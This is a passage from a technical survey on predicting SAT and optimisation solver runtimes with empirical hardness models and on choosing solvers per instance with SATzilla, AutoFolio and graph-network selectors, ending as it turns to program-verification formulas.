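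The last row shows how RMSE can make a model look more accurate than it is. More than three quarters of lp_solve's runs reached the one-hour cutoff, so most of the recorded runtimes are identical and easy to predict closely. The forest's RMSE for lp_solve is close to its RMSE for Minisat on the mixed formulas, but it orders the instances much less accurately for lp_solve.

### Errors of other models

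For Minisat on the mixed formulas, a neural network had an RMSE of 0.62, a single regression tree 0.68, an approximate Gaussian process 0.92 and ridge regression 1.01.

On the mixed optimisation problems, ridge regression had an RMSE of 270 million for CPLEX, which corresponds to an error in runtime of a factor of $10^{270{,}000{,}000}$. Hutter and colleagues attribute this figure to a single outlier. In another experiment, ridge regression predicted a log runtime above $10^{100}$. Its rank correlation on the CPLEX problems was still 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the random forest. It could therefore be used to sort instances by difficulty, but anyone using its predictions to reserve computer time would need to cap them first.

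Hutter and colleagues also included a solver's settings among the model's inputs, so that one model could cover many versions of the same solver. The SAT solver SPEAR has 26 parameters, which allow about $8 \times 10^{17}$ combinations. They trained a forest on 10,000 runs of SPEAR on verification formulas, then tested it on new formulas with new settings. With each run cut off at 300 seconds, the forest's RMSE was 0.45. A few hundred training runs were often enough for a correlation above 0.9 between predicted and true runtimes, and 150 runs with that cutoff take at most 12.5 hours on one machine.

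### What cheap features lose

The researchers also compared forests that used only the cheaper features with forests that used all of them:

| Features used | CryptoMinisat: RMSE | CryptoMinisat: average feature time | CPLEX: RMSE | CPLEX: average feature time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial, mainly size | 1.10 | Almost none | 0.96 | Almost none |
| Up to cheap | 0.73 | 24 s | 0.85 | 0.13 s |
| Up to moderate | 0.74 | 85 s | 0.63 | 6.7 s |
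| All | 0.72 | 231 s | 0.64 | 23 s |

The CryptoMinisat figures are for industrial formulas and the CPLEX figures for the mixed optimisation problems. In both cases the full feature set was hardly better than one that took much less time to compute. On every SAT collection, features that took at most a moderate time to compute gave results statistically indistinguishable from the best.

Brief solver runs may explain where the improvements occur. For SAT, the cheap set already includes short runs of local search and clause learning. For the optimisation problems, five-second CPLEX runs first appear in the moderate set, where the RMSE falls from 0.85 to 0.63. The moderate set also adds other features, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the runs.

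Even features that are quick to compute can take more time than they save. Minisat solved a quarter of the industrial formulas within about five seconds, much less than the average time needed to compute those features. Someone with many such formulas might save time by running the solver for a few seconds first and computing features only for the formulas it hasn't solved.

### From an error to a risk

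One can convert an RMSE into the chance that a run will exceed a time budget. If the errors in the log runtime follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that a run with predicted time $\hat{t}$ takes longer than a budget $b$ is

$$P(T > b) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\log_{10} b - \log_{10} \hat{t}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For a prediction of ten minutes and a budget of one hour, the difference in logarithms is $\log_{10} 6 = 0.778$. With $\sigma = 0.47$ this is 1.66 standard deviations, and the chance of exceeding the hour is about 5 percent.

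The next table gives this chance for three of the errors above. It also shows how much time to allow for a run predicted to take ten minutes so that the risk of running over is 1 percent.

| RMSE | Example | Chance of exceeding one hour | Time to allow for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | Minisat, mixed formulas | 5% | 2 hours |
| 0.72 | CryptoMinisat, industrial formulas | 14% | 8 hours |
| 1.17 | Gurobi, mixed optimisation problems | 25% | 3.7 days |

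The time allowance needed grows much faster than the prediction error. Gurobi's RMSE is two and a half times Minisat's, but its allowance has to be more than 40 times as long.

These figures assume that every prediction is equally uncertain. The forest's uncertainty estimates for each instance are more informative. The average log likelihood measures the quality of such estimates, and is higher when the model gives more probability to the runtimes that occurred. For Minisat on the mixed formulas, a normal distribution with the same spread of 0.47 for every instance would score about −0.66. Hutter and colleagues report that the forest scored −0.33. The approximate Gaussian process scored −4.78, far below the −1.34 that a constant spread equal to its RMSE would give. It was therefore badly overconfident, and a risk calculated from its uncertainty estimates would be much too low.

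### Beyond the cutoff

The calculation also assumes the measured errors are accurate, although many come from runs that never finished. Minisat's median recorded runtime on the mixed formulas is at the one-hour cutoff, so about half of its runs were stopped. The same is true of CryptoMinisat on the industrial formulas.

Suppose a formula would take a week and the forest predicts 50 minutes. The recorded log10 error is 0.08, because the runtime is recorded as 60 minutes. The true error is 2.3, a factor of about 200. The published RMSE therefore measures how well a model predicts runtimes up to an hour and whether it identifies runs that will reach the hour, but not how well it predicts how much longer those runs would have taken.

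The shape of the distribution matters most in this range. If a run predicted to take ten minutes is still going after an hour, the normal distribution with $\sigma = 0.47$ gives it about a one in 600 chance of lasting more than ten hours. If runtimes beyond an hour instead followed a power law with $\alpha = 0.67$, the value for the clause-learning solver Relsat on a logistics problem, the chance would be 21 percent. That value describes repeated runs on one instance, and a solver that restarts may have a lighter tail. Finding out which case applies requires letting at least some runs continue for ten hours.

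### Newer solvers and graph neural networks

Minisat is now an old solver. *GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, December 2025) presents a collection of 107,866 formulas, about 15 times as many as the mixed collection from 2014, with the runtimes of eleven solvers. Most of these solvers were leading entries in the SAT competitions of 2023 and 2024.

Its main purpose is to test graph neural networks. These networks start with a list of numbers for each node of the formula's graph, repeatedly update each node's list using its neighbours' lists, and then combine all the lists into one prediction. In principle, they can find patterns that nobody thought to define as features.

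On formulas with up to 3,000 variables and 15,000 clauses, graph neural networks predicted runtimes more accurately than models using SATzilla's handcrafted features. For larger formulas, the only reported results are for tree-based models using handcrafted features. Stoll and colleagues think current hardware probably cannot handle the graphs in their medium and large datasets. The largest formula has almost 26 million variables, and industrial users often have large formulas like it.

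The comparison on small formulas also mixes learned and handcrafted features, because each node in the graph starts with numbers that people designed, such as how many Horn clauses a variable appears in. Many of these numbers were inspired by SATzilla's features. One generator also produced 29,994 of the formulas, all small enough for the small dataset. A network could do well on these by learning patterns specific to that generator, without learning much that applies to other formulas.

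The errors in GraphBench are not directly comparable with those from 2014, because GraphBench treats stopped runs differently. It records an unsolved formula as having taken ten times the cutoff, a common penalty in solver competitions, and models predict the logarithm of that value. If a model predicts the cutoff for an unsolved formula, its error is 0 under the 2014 rule and 1 under GraphBench's. The penalty rewards models that separate solved from unsolved formulas, but it is as arbitrary as the 2014 rule of recording one hour, since the true runtime could be twice the cutoff or a million times as long.

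Variation between runs on the same formula also limits the accuracy of any model that sees only the formula, however good its features are.

### From small instances to large ones

Models would be especially useful if researchers could train them on small instances, which are quick to solve, and apply them to large ones. Sharman and Hassini (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Comparative algorithm performance evaluation and prediction for the maximum clique problem*. The problem is to find the largest clique in a graph, meaning the largest group of nodes that are all connected to one another.

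One model predicted which of five algorithms would do best on a score that combines speed with the size of the clique found. It was trained on 6,138 graphs from social networks and similar sources, with a median of 47 nodes. It was then tested on 34 difficult benchmark graphs with a median of 945 nodes, the largest of which had 4,000 nodes and 7.4 million edges.

The paper reports that the model chose the best algorithm for 30 of the 34 test graphs. In its results table, however, the predicted and best algorithms differ on at least seven graphs, so the correct number is at most 27. This is still a good result given how different the training and test graphs were. The algorithm MOMC was best on 75 percent of the training graphs but only a handful of the test graphs. FastWClq was best most often on the test graphs, after being best on just 0.3 percent of the training graphs.

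The model did badly on the largest graph. The algorithm it selected ran to the 1,800-second limit and found a clique of 71 nodes, while FastWClq found one of 87 nodes in 705 seconds.

Choosing the best of five algorithms is easier than predicting how long any of them will take. No run on the training graphs lasted more than 7.4 seconds, so a random forest trained on those runtimes could never predict more than that, even if it ranked the algorithms perfectly. Yet several runs on the test graphs reached the limit of 1,800 seconds. Sharman and Hassini's experiment therefore provides evidence that relative performance can carry over from small instances to large ones, but it does not test whether runtime predictions do.

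### What learning theory guarantees

Statistical learning theory can guarantee that a model will do about as well on new instances as on its training data if both come from the same source. Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, apply this theory to runtime prediction. They assume that the training instances are independent draws from a fixed but unknown distribution, and that every cost lies between 0 and a maximum $H$.

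The number of training instances needed depends on how flexible the set of possible predictors is, because a very flexible set can fit any pattern in the training data, including patterns due to chance. Pseudo-dimension measures this flexibility. It is the size of the largest group of instances that the set can "shatter". The set shatters a group if each instance can be assigned a threshold so that, for every way of labelling the instances "above" or "below", some predictor in the set matches all the labels.

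For weighted sums of $d$ features, the pseudo-dimension is at most $d$. For regression trees with at most $\ell$ nodes, it is at most proportional to $\ell \log(\ell d)$. To find a weighted sum whose expected squared error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, it is enough to have about

$$m \approx \frac{H^4}{\varepsilon^2}\, d$$

instances, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

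In practice, this number is far higher than needed. Runtimes between 0.005 seconds and an hour span about 6 units on the base-10 logarithmic scale, so $H = 6$. With 20 terms and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 2.6 million instances. Hutter and colleagues had 7,012 mixed formulas, and training their forest on only half of them raised its RMSE only from 0.47 to 0.55. Predicting seconds instead of logarithms would make $H$ 3,600, and $H^4$ alone would be over 100 trillion.

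The guarantee is only relative to the best predictor in the chosen set. If the features say little about runtime, even the best weighted sum will predict poorly, and more data won't help. The guarantee also covers only the average error, so errors on rare instances can still be very large. Because it assumes a maximum runtime, it applies to runtimes up to a cutoff, not to how long the solver would have run without one.

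The most restrictive assumption is that new instances come from the same distribution as the training data. It fails when a company starts to verify a new type of circuit, and more severely when someone chooses instances to mislead the model. Gupta and Roughgarden also studied the related task of choosing an algorithm for each instance in a sequence that need not come from any distribution. They proved that, for some natural families of algorithms, no learning method can guarantee that its average performance will approach that of the best single algorithm in hindsight.

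### Why no cheap predictor is right about every program

A second limit holds regardless of the amount of data. Suppose there were a predictor that could take any program and any input and determine whether the program would run for more than $b$ steps. Suppose also that it always answered in far fewer than $b$ steps. One could then write a program $q$ that takes the text of a program $p$ as its input and works as follows:

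1. It runs the predictor on the program $p$ with the text of $p$ as input.
2. If the answer is "more than $b$ steps", it stops immediately.
3. If the answer is "at most $b$ steps", it counts to $b$ and then stops.

When $q$ runs on its own text, a prediction of "more than $b$ steps" makes it stop soon after the predictor finishes, in far fewer than $b$ steps, and a prediction of "at most $b$ steps" makes it run for more than $b$ steps. Either prediction is wrong, so the predictor can't be right about every program.

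This is a diagonal argument, the method Alan Turing used in 1936 to show that no program can decide for every program whether it halts. Here every program involved halts, and the limit is on the predictor's speed. Running a program for $b$ steps always reveals whether it needs more than $b$, and by this argument no method that works for all programs is much faster. Allowing approximate answers doesn't help, because if $q$ counts to $1{,}000b$ in step 3, the predictor is wrong by a factor of about 1,000.

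The argument depends on $q$ containing a copy of the predictor and doing the opposite of what it predicts. Minisat doesn't do this, and a predictor for Minisat has to be right about only one program. The argument therefore doesn't rule out an accurate, fast predictor for a fixed solver. Some solvers have almost perfectly predictable runtimes. For example, if a solver always tries all $2^n$ assignments, even after finding a solution, its runtime depends almost entirely on the size of the formula.

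For other fixed solvers, accurate prediction is as hard as SAT. One example is a solver that tries the assignments in a fixed order, starting with every variable false and changing the first variable least often, and stops at the first solution. Given any formula with $n$ variables, we can put ten new variables in front and add clauses that force them all to be false. If the original formula is satisfiable, the solver finds a solution within its first $2^n$ attempts. If not, it makes all $2^{n+10}$, which is at least 1,024 times as many. A predictor that was always within a factor of 30 of the true runtime could therefore determine whether the original formula is satisfiable, and if it ran in polynomial time, P would equal NP.

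Minisat would set the ten new variables immediately, so this particular construction does not work against it. Even for the simple solver, the result applies only to a predictor that is right about every formula. A model can predict runtime to within a factor of three on most formulas of a familiar kind without contradicting this result or the diagonal argument.

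## Algorithm portfolios and SATzilla

Choosing a solver for each instance became the best-known use of empirical hardness models, largely through the program SATzilla. A runtime prediction that is wrong by a factor of three can still be good enough for this, because two solvers' runtimes on the same instance can differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Rice's algorithm selection problem

John Rice stated the general problem in 1976: given a set of instances, a set of algorithms and a performance measure, find a rule that assigns an algorithm to each instance to maximize performance. In Rice's refined version, the rule $S$ uses only the features $f(x)$ of an instance $x$, so the algorithm it selects is $S(f(x))$. Kotthoff reports in the 2012 survey *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* that most practical systems follow this version. Rice considered finding good features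 one of the "most important, yet nebulous" parts of the problem.

The usual alternative is to test every solver on a representative set of instances and always use the one with the best average performance. Xu and colleagues call this "winner-take-all" and point out that it leads people to neglect solvers that are poor on average but excellent on particular instances.

Kotthoff notes that selectors have improved performance on many kinds of problems that people want to solve. The "No Free Lunch" theorems give a theoretical reason to doubt that selection can work, because they state that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, and a selector is itself an algorithm. Kotthoff notes that researchers dispute whether the theorems apply.

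### The single best and the virtual best solver

Researchers judge a selector against two reference points. The single best solver is the solver that performs best overall when used on every instance. The virtual best solver is an imaginary selector that picks the fastest solver for each instance and spends no time choosing. The following table gives made-up runtimes in seconds for three solvers on four instances.

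| Instance | Solver A | Solver B | Solver C | Virtual best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 200 | 900 | 10 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 300 | 750 | 40 |
| 4 | 950 | 200 | 130 | 130 |
| Mean | 500 | 200 | 450 | 50 |

The single best solver is B, with a mean of 200 seconds, although it is never the fastest. The virtual best solver has a mean of 50 seconds, so the gap is 150 seconds. If a selector has a mean of $m_S$, the share of the gap that it closes is

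$$\frac{m_{\text{SBS}} - m_S}{m_{\text{SBS}} - m_{\text{VBS}}},$$

where SBS and VBS stand for the single best and virtual best solvers. The share is 1 for perfect choices, 0 for a selector no better than always running B, and negative for one that is worse.

Suppose one selector picks A, C, A and B for the four instances. Its mean is 67.5 seconds, and it closes 88 percent of the gap. A second selector picks A, A, A and C. Its mean is 295 seconds, and it closes −63 percent of the gap. Both picked the fastest solver for three of the four instances, but the first selector's mistake added 70 seconds to its total, while the second's added 980.

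Time spent computing features also counts. If features took 30 seconds per instance, the first selector's share would fall from 88 to 68 percent.

### Running solvers in parallel

An alternative to choosing one algorithm is to run several in parallel, possibly with unequal shares of the processor's time. Bernardo Huberman, Rajan Lukose and Tad Hogg introduced the term "algorithm portfolio" for this approach in 1997. Carla Gomes and Bart Selman studied such portfolios for randomised solvers, whose heavy-tailed runtimes make it risky to rely on a single run.

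If three solvers share one processor equally until the first finishes, each instance takes three times as long as it would with the fastest solver alone. In the example this gives a mean of 150 seconds, which is less than B's and closes a third of the gap without any features or predictions. With three processors the mean time falls to 50 seconds, but the total processor time is still 150 seconds.

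This protection takes more time with each added solver. Adding a fourth solver that is never the fastest would raise the mean to 200 seconds, the same as always running B. A selector runs only one solver, but when it chooses badly, the run takes as long as that solver needs. Xu and colleagues treat the two approaches as the ends of a spectrum and use "portfolio" for everything on it. Both approaches can help because an instance that is slow for one solver may be fast for another.

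Some selectors predate empirical hardness models. In 1998 Lionel Lobjois and Michel Lemaître chose between optimisation algorithms by using Knuth's method to estimate the size of each one's search tree.

### How SATzilla solves a formula

SATzilla combines brief runs of fixed solvers with a choice based on predictions. The 2007 version, SATzilla07, handles a new formula as follows:

1. It runs one or two pre-solvers for a few seconds. For random and handmade formulas, these are the complete solver March_dl04 for five seconds and then the local search solver SAPS for two.
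2. If the formula is still unsolved, it computes the features, with a limit of 60 seconds. If this fails or takes too long, it runs a backup solver chosen in advance and skips the remaining steps.
3. It predicts the runtime of each solver in the portfolio from the features.
4. It runs the solver with the lowest predicted runtime.
5. If that solver crashes, it runs the one with the next lowest prediction.

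Pre-solvers solve easy formulas before SATzilla computes any features. On the random formulas, March_dl04 solved 48 percent within five seconds, and SAPS solved 29 percent of the rest in another two, so about 63 percent needed no prediction. Xu and colleagues chose SAPS because its runtimes were almost uncorrelated with those of March_dl04. Pre-solving also lets the models specialise in the harder formulas that remain, but it adds up to seven seconds to the time spent on each of them.

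The backup solver matters mainly for industrial formulas, which can be very large. Feature computation took about three seconds on a typical random formula but reached the 60-second limit on 19 percent of industrial ones. The backup for these was Eureka, which did best on the formulas where feature computation timed out.

SATzilla07 uses the ridge regressions and hierarchical models described earlier, which Xu and colleagues built from 4,811 formulas, 48 features and seven candidate solvers. All seven were complete solvers, because a local search solver would waste the whole run if SATzilla picked it for an unsatisfiable formula. A local search solver used as a pre-solver could waste only two seconds.

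### Results in 2007

SATzilla07 won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition, where more than 30 solvers competed in each category. Two golds were in categories that mixed satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, one random and one handmade, and the third was for unsatisfiable handmade formulas. The rules limited each team to three entries, so Xu and colleagues did not enter a version for industrial formulas, but they built one afterwards.

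Their own tests compared each version with the best of its component solvers, counting the time for pre-solving and features:

| Formulas | Average runtime | Formulas solved within 1,200 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Less than a third of the best solver's | 20% more |
| Handmade | About 45% lower | 13% more |
| Industrial | About 23% lower | 9% more |
| All three kinds | 159 seconds against 389 | 20% more |

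The gain was smallest on industrial formulas. Eureka alone already solved 84 percent of those that any of the seven solvers could solve, so choosing among the solvers could help less. Computing the features also took about 14 seconds on average, and on 15.5 percent of the test formulas SATzilla stopped the feature computation and ran Eureka instead.

### Why dropping a solver can help

Adding a solver can never make the virtual best solver slower, but it can make a real selector slower if the selector runs the new solver on the wrong instances. A solver is therefore worth including only if the selector can predict when to use it. In the example above, the second selector averaged 295 seconds because it ran A on instance 2. Removing A raises the virtual best mean from 50 to 162.5 seconds, but if the selector then chooses correctly between B and C, its own mean falls from 295 to 162.5 seconds.

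Xu and colleagues therefore tried every subset of the seven solvers and chose the subset that did best on formulas set aside for tuning. The version for random formulas included three solvers, the industrial version four, and the other two versions five each. None included the solver Vallst.

Testing every subset of solvers becomes too slow as the number of solvers grows. A later version of SATzilla had 19 candidate solvers, which allow over 500,000 subsets, and 288 combinations of pre-solvers and time limits to compare. It replaced the exhaustive search with a randomised one that adds or removes one solver at a time, usually keeping the change only if the portfolio improves.

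### From predicting runtimes to avoiding costly mistakes

That later version also predicted each solver's score under the competition's rules instead of its runtime. The rules reward both solving a formula and solving it quickly. A run that times out scores zero, so censored runs need no correction. The portfolio could now include local search solvers, because they score zero on unsatisfiable formulas. On random formulas, the average runtime fell from 218 seconds to 84, although automatic choice of pre-solvers and the new local search solvers also contributed.

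SATzilla2012 replaced regression with classification. A regression model is trained to predict every runtime closely, even where more precision could not change the choice of solver. If one solver takes a second and another takes an hour, a prediction for the slow one can be wrong by a factor of ten without affecting the choice. A classifier is trained to predict the choice directly, but an ordinary classifier treats all mistakes alike. It would rate the two selectors in the example as equally good because each makes three correct choices.

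Cost-sensitive classification weights each mistake by the time it loses. Zhang, Ghose and colleagues (2024), in *GraSS*, give the details of a version they rebuilt for comparison:

1. For every pair of solvers, train a random forest to predict which of the two is faster.
2. Weight each training instance by the difference between the two solvers' runtimes.
3. For a new instance, let each forest vote for one solver of its pair, and run the solver with the most votes.

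Seven solvers make 21 pairs, so there are 21 forests. In the example, B and C differ by 700 seconds on instance 1 and by 70 seconds on instance 4, so instance 1 has ten times the weight of instance 4 in the forest for that pair. Instances on which both solvers take equally long have no weight.

### ASlib and AutoFolio

To train or test a selector, researchers need the runtime of every solver on every instance. *ASlib* (2015) presents a library of such data, which lets people compare selectors without running any solvers. Release 2.0 had 17 scenarios from six problem areas, and by 2024 the library had grown to 44. According to *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024), collecting the runtimes took more than 100 days of processor time for some of these scenarios and up to three years for a few.

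No selection method is best on all the scenarios, so *AutoFolio* (Lindauer, Hoos and colleagues, 2015) automates the choice. It searches over combinations of selectors, ways of filtering and transforming the features, and pre-solving schedules, and keeps the combination that works best on the training data. Lindauer and colleagues report that AutoFolio was on average between 1.3 and 15.4 times as fast as the single best solver, depending on the scenario. These speedups are hard to interpret without the virtual best time, because a speedup of 1.3 may be close to the maximum possible in one scenario and far below it in another.

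Two open competitions, in 2015 and 2017, compared selectors on such scenarios. Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018), in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, found that performance had improved over the years and was very good on some scenarios but could still improve on others. Different methods again won on different scenarios, which led the survey *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018) to suggest applying algorithm selection to the selectors themselves.

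### New features for newer formulas

SATzilla's feature program dates from 2012, and competition formulas have since grown. The program failed to compute even its most basic group of features for more than 20 percent of the formulas in the 2023 SAT Competition. Shavit and Hoos (2024), in *Revisiting SATZilla Features in 2024*, updated the preprocessor and the solvers used for probing, fixed memory errors and let users set the time limits. The new program computes the basic group for every formula.

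Shavit and Hoos then trained AutoFolio to choose among the ten best solvers from each of the 2022 and 2023 competitions. They report in the abstract that the new features closed up to 15 times as much of the gap as the old ones, but in the text they describe the improvement as a few percent. If both descriptions apply to the same competition, the old features closed less than one percent of the gap there and the new ones a few percent.

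Luck may be one reason so much of the gap remains open. Zhang and colleagues took 30 competition formulas, shuffled the clauses of each 20 times, and ran the solver Kissat on every version. Shuffling leaves the formula logically unchanged, but it sometimes changed the runtime enormously. The virtual best solver benefits from such accidents because it picks whichever solver turned out to be fastest.

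Suppose two solvers each take either 10 or 1,000 seconds on every instance, with equal probability and independently of each other. Each has a mean of 505 seconds. The virtual best solver is slow only when both are slow, so its mean is 257.5 seconds, about half that of the single best solver. A selector that sees only the instance cannot achieve any of this reduction, but running both solvers in parallel on two processors can.

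### Selectors using graph neural networks

GraSS, a solver selector by Zhang and colleagues, applies a graph neural network to the formula's graph. Its training penalises expected lost time, much as the weights in SATzilla2012 do. The researchers tested it with seven solvers on 78,727 formulas from circuit design and 2,088 from past competitions. They compared it with weakened versions of SATzilla that lacked pre-solving and probing features.

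| | Circuits: solver time | Circuits: feature time | Competition: solver time | Competition: feature time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best solver | 383 s | None | 251 s | None |
| SATzilla2012, simplified | 344 s | 9 s | 222 s | 194 s |
| GraSS | 342 s | 1 s | 220 s | 34 s |

GraSS had the lowest solver times even though it picked the fastest solver less often than the simplified SATzilla2012 (26 percent of the time on the competition formulas, against 37 percent). When GraSS picked a slower solver, it lost less time than SATzilla2012 did.

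The main results leave out the time taken to compute features, which Zhang and colleagues report separately because it depends on how the formulas are stored. Including it changes the conclusion for the competition formulas, because the total rises to about 254 seconds for GraSS and 416 for the simplified SATzilla2012, and always running the single best solver would have been faster than either. On the circuit formulas, both selectors still save time. Zhang and colleagues do not report the virtual best time, so the share of the gap closed is unknown.

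Stoll and colleagues also tested selectors in GraphBench, the 2025 benchmark whose runtime predictions the previous section described. Graph neural networks closed more of the gap than selectors using SATzilla's features. Of the selectors using SATzilla's features, only one that predicts the runtime difference for each pair of solvers beat the single best solver. Selectors using these features did better on large formulas, where solving takes so long that the time spent computing features matters less.

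Graph networks have also been effective on other problems. *Instance-Aware Algorithm Selection for Maximum Clique via a Dual-Channel Graph Neural Architecture* (2025) reports a selector that was 8.27 times as fast as the single best solver, which averaged 201 seconds. On one family of highly structured graphs, the selector cut the share of runs that timed out from 29 percent to 5 percent, though it fell short of the virtual best solver there. For the travelling salesman problem, *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) compares the tours that solvers find within 10 or 60 seconds. It reports shares of the gap in tour cost, listed in the table further below.

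### Features without a human designer

Most of these systems still rely on experts to design features for each kind of problem. *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* (2026) introduces ZeroFolio, which needs no hand-designed features. It reads the instance file as plain text and uses a pretrained model to turn the text into a list of numbers. It then picks the solver that did best on the training instances with the most similar numbers. On the three scenarios with published results for AutoFolio, ZeroFolio came within 6 to 9 percent of it.

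In *Synthesizing Feature Extractors*, Xia, Ansótegui and Szeider (2026) had a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini from April 2025, write a Python program that computes 50 features. The model receives a description of the problem in MiniZinc, a language for stating constraint problems. It writes the program, then checks, repairs and runs it until it works. Producing each program takes about three and a half minutes and costs about 27 cents. For vehicle routing, the features include how unevenly demand is spread over the customers and how central the depot is. People can read and edit the program, which they cannot do with the numbers that ZeroFolio uses.

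The study, published in August 2026, covers three problems and five solvers. The following table shows how often selectors picked the best solver on test instances, using random forests:

| Problem | Single best solver | Expert features | Features written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle routing | 79.5% | 82.4% | 85.3% |
| Car sequencing | 49.0% | 54.7% | 58.1% |
| Error-correcting codes | 78.2% | 76.4% | 84.7% |

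The largest improvement, 8.3 percentage points, was on error-correcting codes, where the expert features did worse than always using the single best solver. With a stronger learning method, the improvement there was 5.4 points. The language model's figures come from the best of three programs for each problem. Over ten programs, the worst for error-correcting codes still reached 81.6 percent with random forests. But on car sequencing, the average program did slightly worse than the expert features when both used the stronger learning method.

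Car sequencing also shows why accuracy is an incomplete measure. The selectors picked the best solver for an instance more often than always using the single best solver would have, but their picks had a worse average rank because their wrong picks tended to be poor ones. AutoFolio fell back on the single best solver for all three problems, so it closed none of the gap.

Pellegrino and Mauro (2026), in *Using Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Algorithm Selection in Constraint Optimisation*, published in October, derive features from a graph without training a neural network. They turn each instance into a graph with nodes for its variables, numbers, operations and constraints. The Weisfeiler-Leman method then works as follows:

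1. Give each node a colour according to its type.
2. Give each node a new colour that depends on its own colour and the colours of its neighbours. Two nodes get the same new colour only if both match.
3. Repeat step 2 a fixed number of times, here once or twice.
4. Count the nodes of each colour. These counts are the features.

In a chain of three identical nodes, for example, one round gives the two ends one colour and the middle another, so the counts are 2 and 1. The method can't tell some graphs apart. It always gives a ring of six nodes and two separate triangles the same counts, because every node in both has two neighbours. Standard graph neural networks have the same limitation.

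Pellegrino and Mauro's best version changes step 2 for constraints that can apply to any number of variables, such as "all of these must differ". In the basic method, such a constraint on three variables gets a different colour from one on four. Their best version gives both the same colour and records the number of connections separately.

The evaluation used 289 instances from recent MiniZinc competitions and three solvers. The table below compares the sets of features, each with the learning method that suited it best. With random forests for both sets, the expert features were slightly better than most of the new ones, so the advantage shown in the table is small and depends on the learning method. The results exclude the time to compute the features, which was under a second for most instances.

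These are the shares of the gap between the single best and virtual best solvers that the 2026 studies allow one to compare:

| Selector | Measure of performance | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network, travelling salesman, 10 seconds | Cost of the tour found | 73% |
| Graph network, travelling salesman, 60 seconds | Cost of the tour found | 66% |
| Weisfeiler-Leman features, MiniZinc instances | Competition score | 48% |
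| Expert features, the same MiniZinc instances | Competition score | 45% |
| Features written by a language model, three problems | How often the best solver is picked | 29–31% |

The last row is derived from the best accuracies in the study by Xia and colleagues, since the virtual best solver is right every time by definition. The rows use different metrics, none of which measures runtime, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

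### The order of solvers and the absolute time

A good selector can be a poor predictor of runtime. One can write the log runtime of solver $s$ on instance $x$ as

$$\log t_s(x) = h(x) + d_s(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the average over all the solvers in the portfolio and $d_s(x)$ is how far solver $s$ departs from it. The fastest solver is the one with the smallest $d_s(x)$. The shared part $h(x)$ is the same for every solver, so an error in predicting it never changes the choice.

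Suppose a model predicts 10, 20 and 40 minutes for three solvers that would actually take 10, 20 and 40 days. Every prediction is too low by a factor of 1,440, but the selector still picks the fastest solver because the order is correct. The same errors would badly mislead an overseer who has set aside an hour for a check and must decide whether to start it. If only one method of checking is available, there is nothing to select, so only the absolute time matters.

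Fairly accurate predictions can also lead to the wrong choice of solver. On instance 4 of the example, B takes 200 seconds and C takes 130. Predictions of 150 seconds for B and 180 for C are both within 40 percent of the truth, but they put the solvers in the wrong order, so the selector picks B and takes 70 seconds longer than necessary. Either prediction is still accurate enough to judge whether its solver will finish within ten minutes.

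Tests of selectors also leave out the instances that such a person would most want to identify. If every solver reaches the cutoff on an instance, all choices are equally bad and the instance adds nothing to the gap. Researchers therefore often remove these instances, as Xu and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues dropped the formulas that no solver finished within 1,500 seconds, and Pellegrino and Mauro dropped the instances for which no solver found a solution. Removing them is reasonable when the question is which solver to run, but a selector that closes most of the gap on the remaining instances may still be unable to recognise the ones that no solver in the portfolio can solve.

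The move to classification widened this difference. SATzilla07 predicted a runtime for each solver, so a user could compare the lowest prediction with a checking budget before starting. The votes in SATzilla2012 select a solver but don't predict its runtime, so setting a budget requires a separate runtime model.

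## Predicting the cost of verifying programs and neural networks

Program verifiers turn a claim about a program into logical formulas and pass them to a solver. Most of the time needed to check the claim is then the solver's runtime, which one can try to predict with a hardness model.

### From a program to a formula

Here is a two-line program for finding the absolute value of a number:

1. If $x < 0$, replace $x$ with $-x$.
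2. Return $x$.

Suppose the claim is that the result, $y$, is never negative. The verifier describes what the program does and adds the opposite of the claim:

$$\big[(x < 0 \wedge y = -x) \vee (x \ge 0 \wedge y = x)\big] \wedge y < 0.$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". Any solution would include an input that makes the program return a negative number. But if $x$ is negative, $y = -x$ is positive, and otherwise $y = x$ is at least 0. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, so no input violates the claim.

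The proof applies to the real program only if the formula describes the machine accurately. An 8-bit signed number lies between −128 and 127, and on most machines negating −128 gives −128, because 128 does not fit. With 8-bit arithmetic, the formula has the solution $x = -128$, which is a real bug. The proof also covers only the stated claim, and a program that always returned 0 would satisfy that claim too.

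Researchers call such a formula a verification condition. Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cazamariposas* that, in a large project, each verification condition combines the negated claim about a procedure with axioms about the programming language and the procedures already verified. There may be thousands of axioms.

These formulas contain numbers, arrays and other data that plain SAT lacks, so verifiers use solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver combines a SAT solver with procedures for particular subjects, such as arithmetic. *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "$x < 0$, $y < 0$, and either $x + y > 0$ or $xy < 0$". The SAT solver treats the four comparisons as true-or-false variables, and the first two must be true. If it also sets $x + y > 0$ to true, the arithmetic procedure reports a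 conflict, because the sum of two negative numbers is negative. If it sets $xy < 0$ to true instead, the procedure reports another conflict, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. No option remains, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

Many program proofs also need axioms that hold for every value of a variable. The solver applies such an axiom to particular values that come up during the search, and it uses heuristics to choose applications likely to help. No algorithm can decide every formula of this kind, so the solver may return "unknown" or run until the cutoff.

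### Choosing a solver for program proofs

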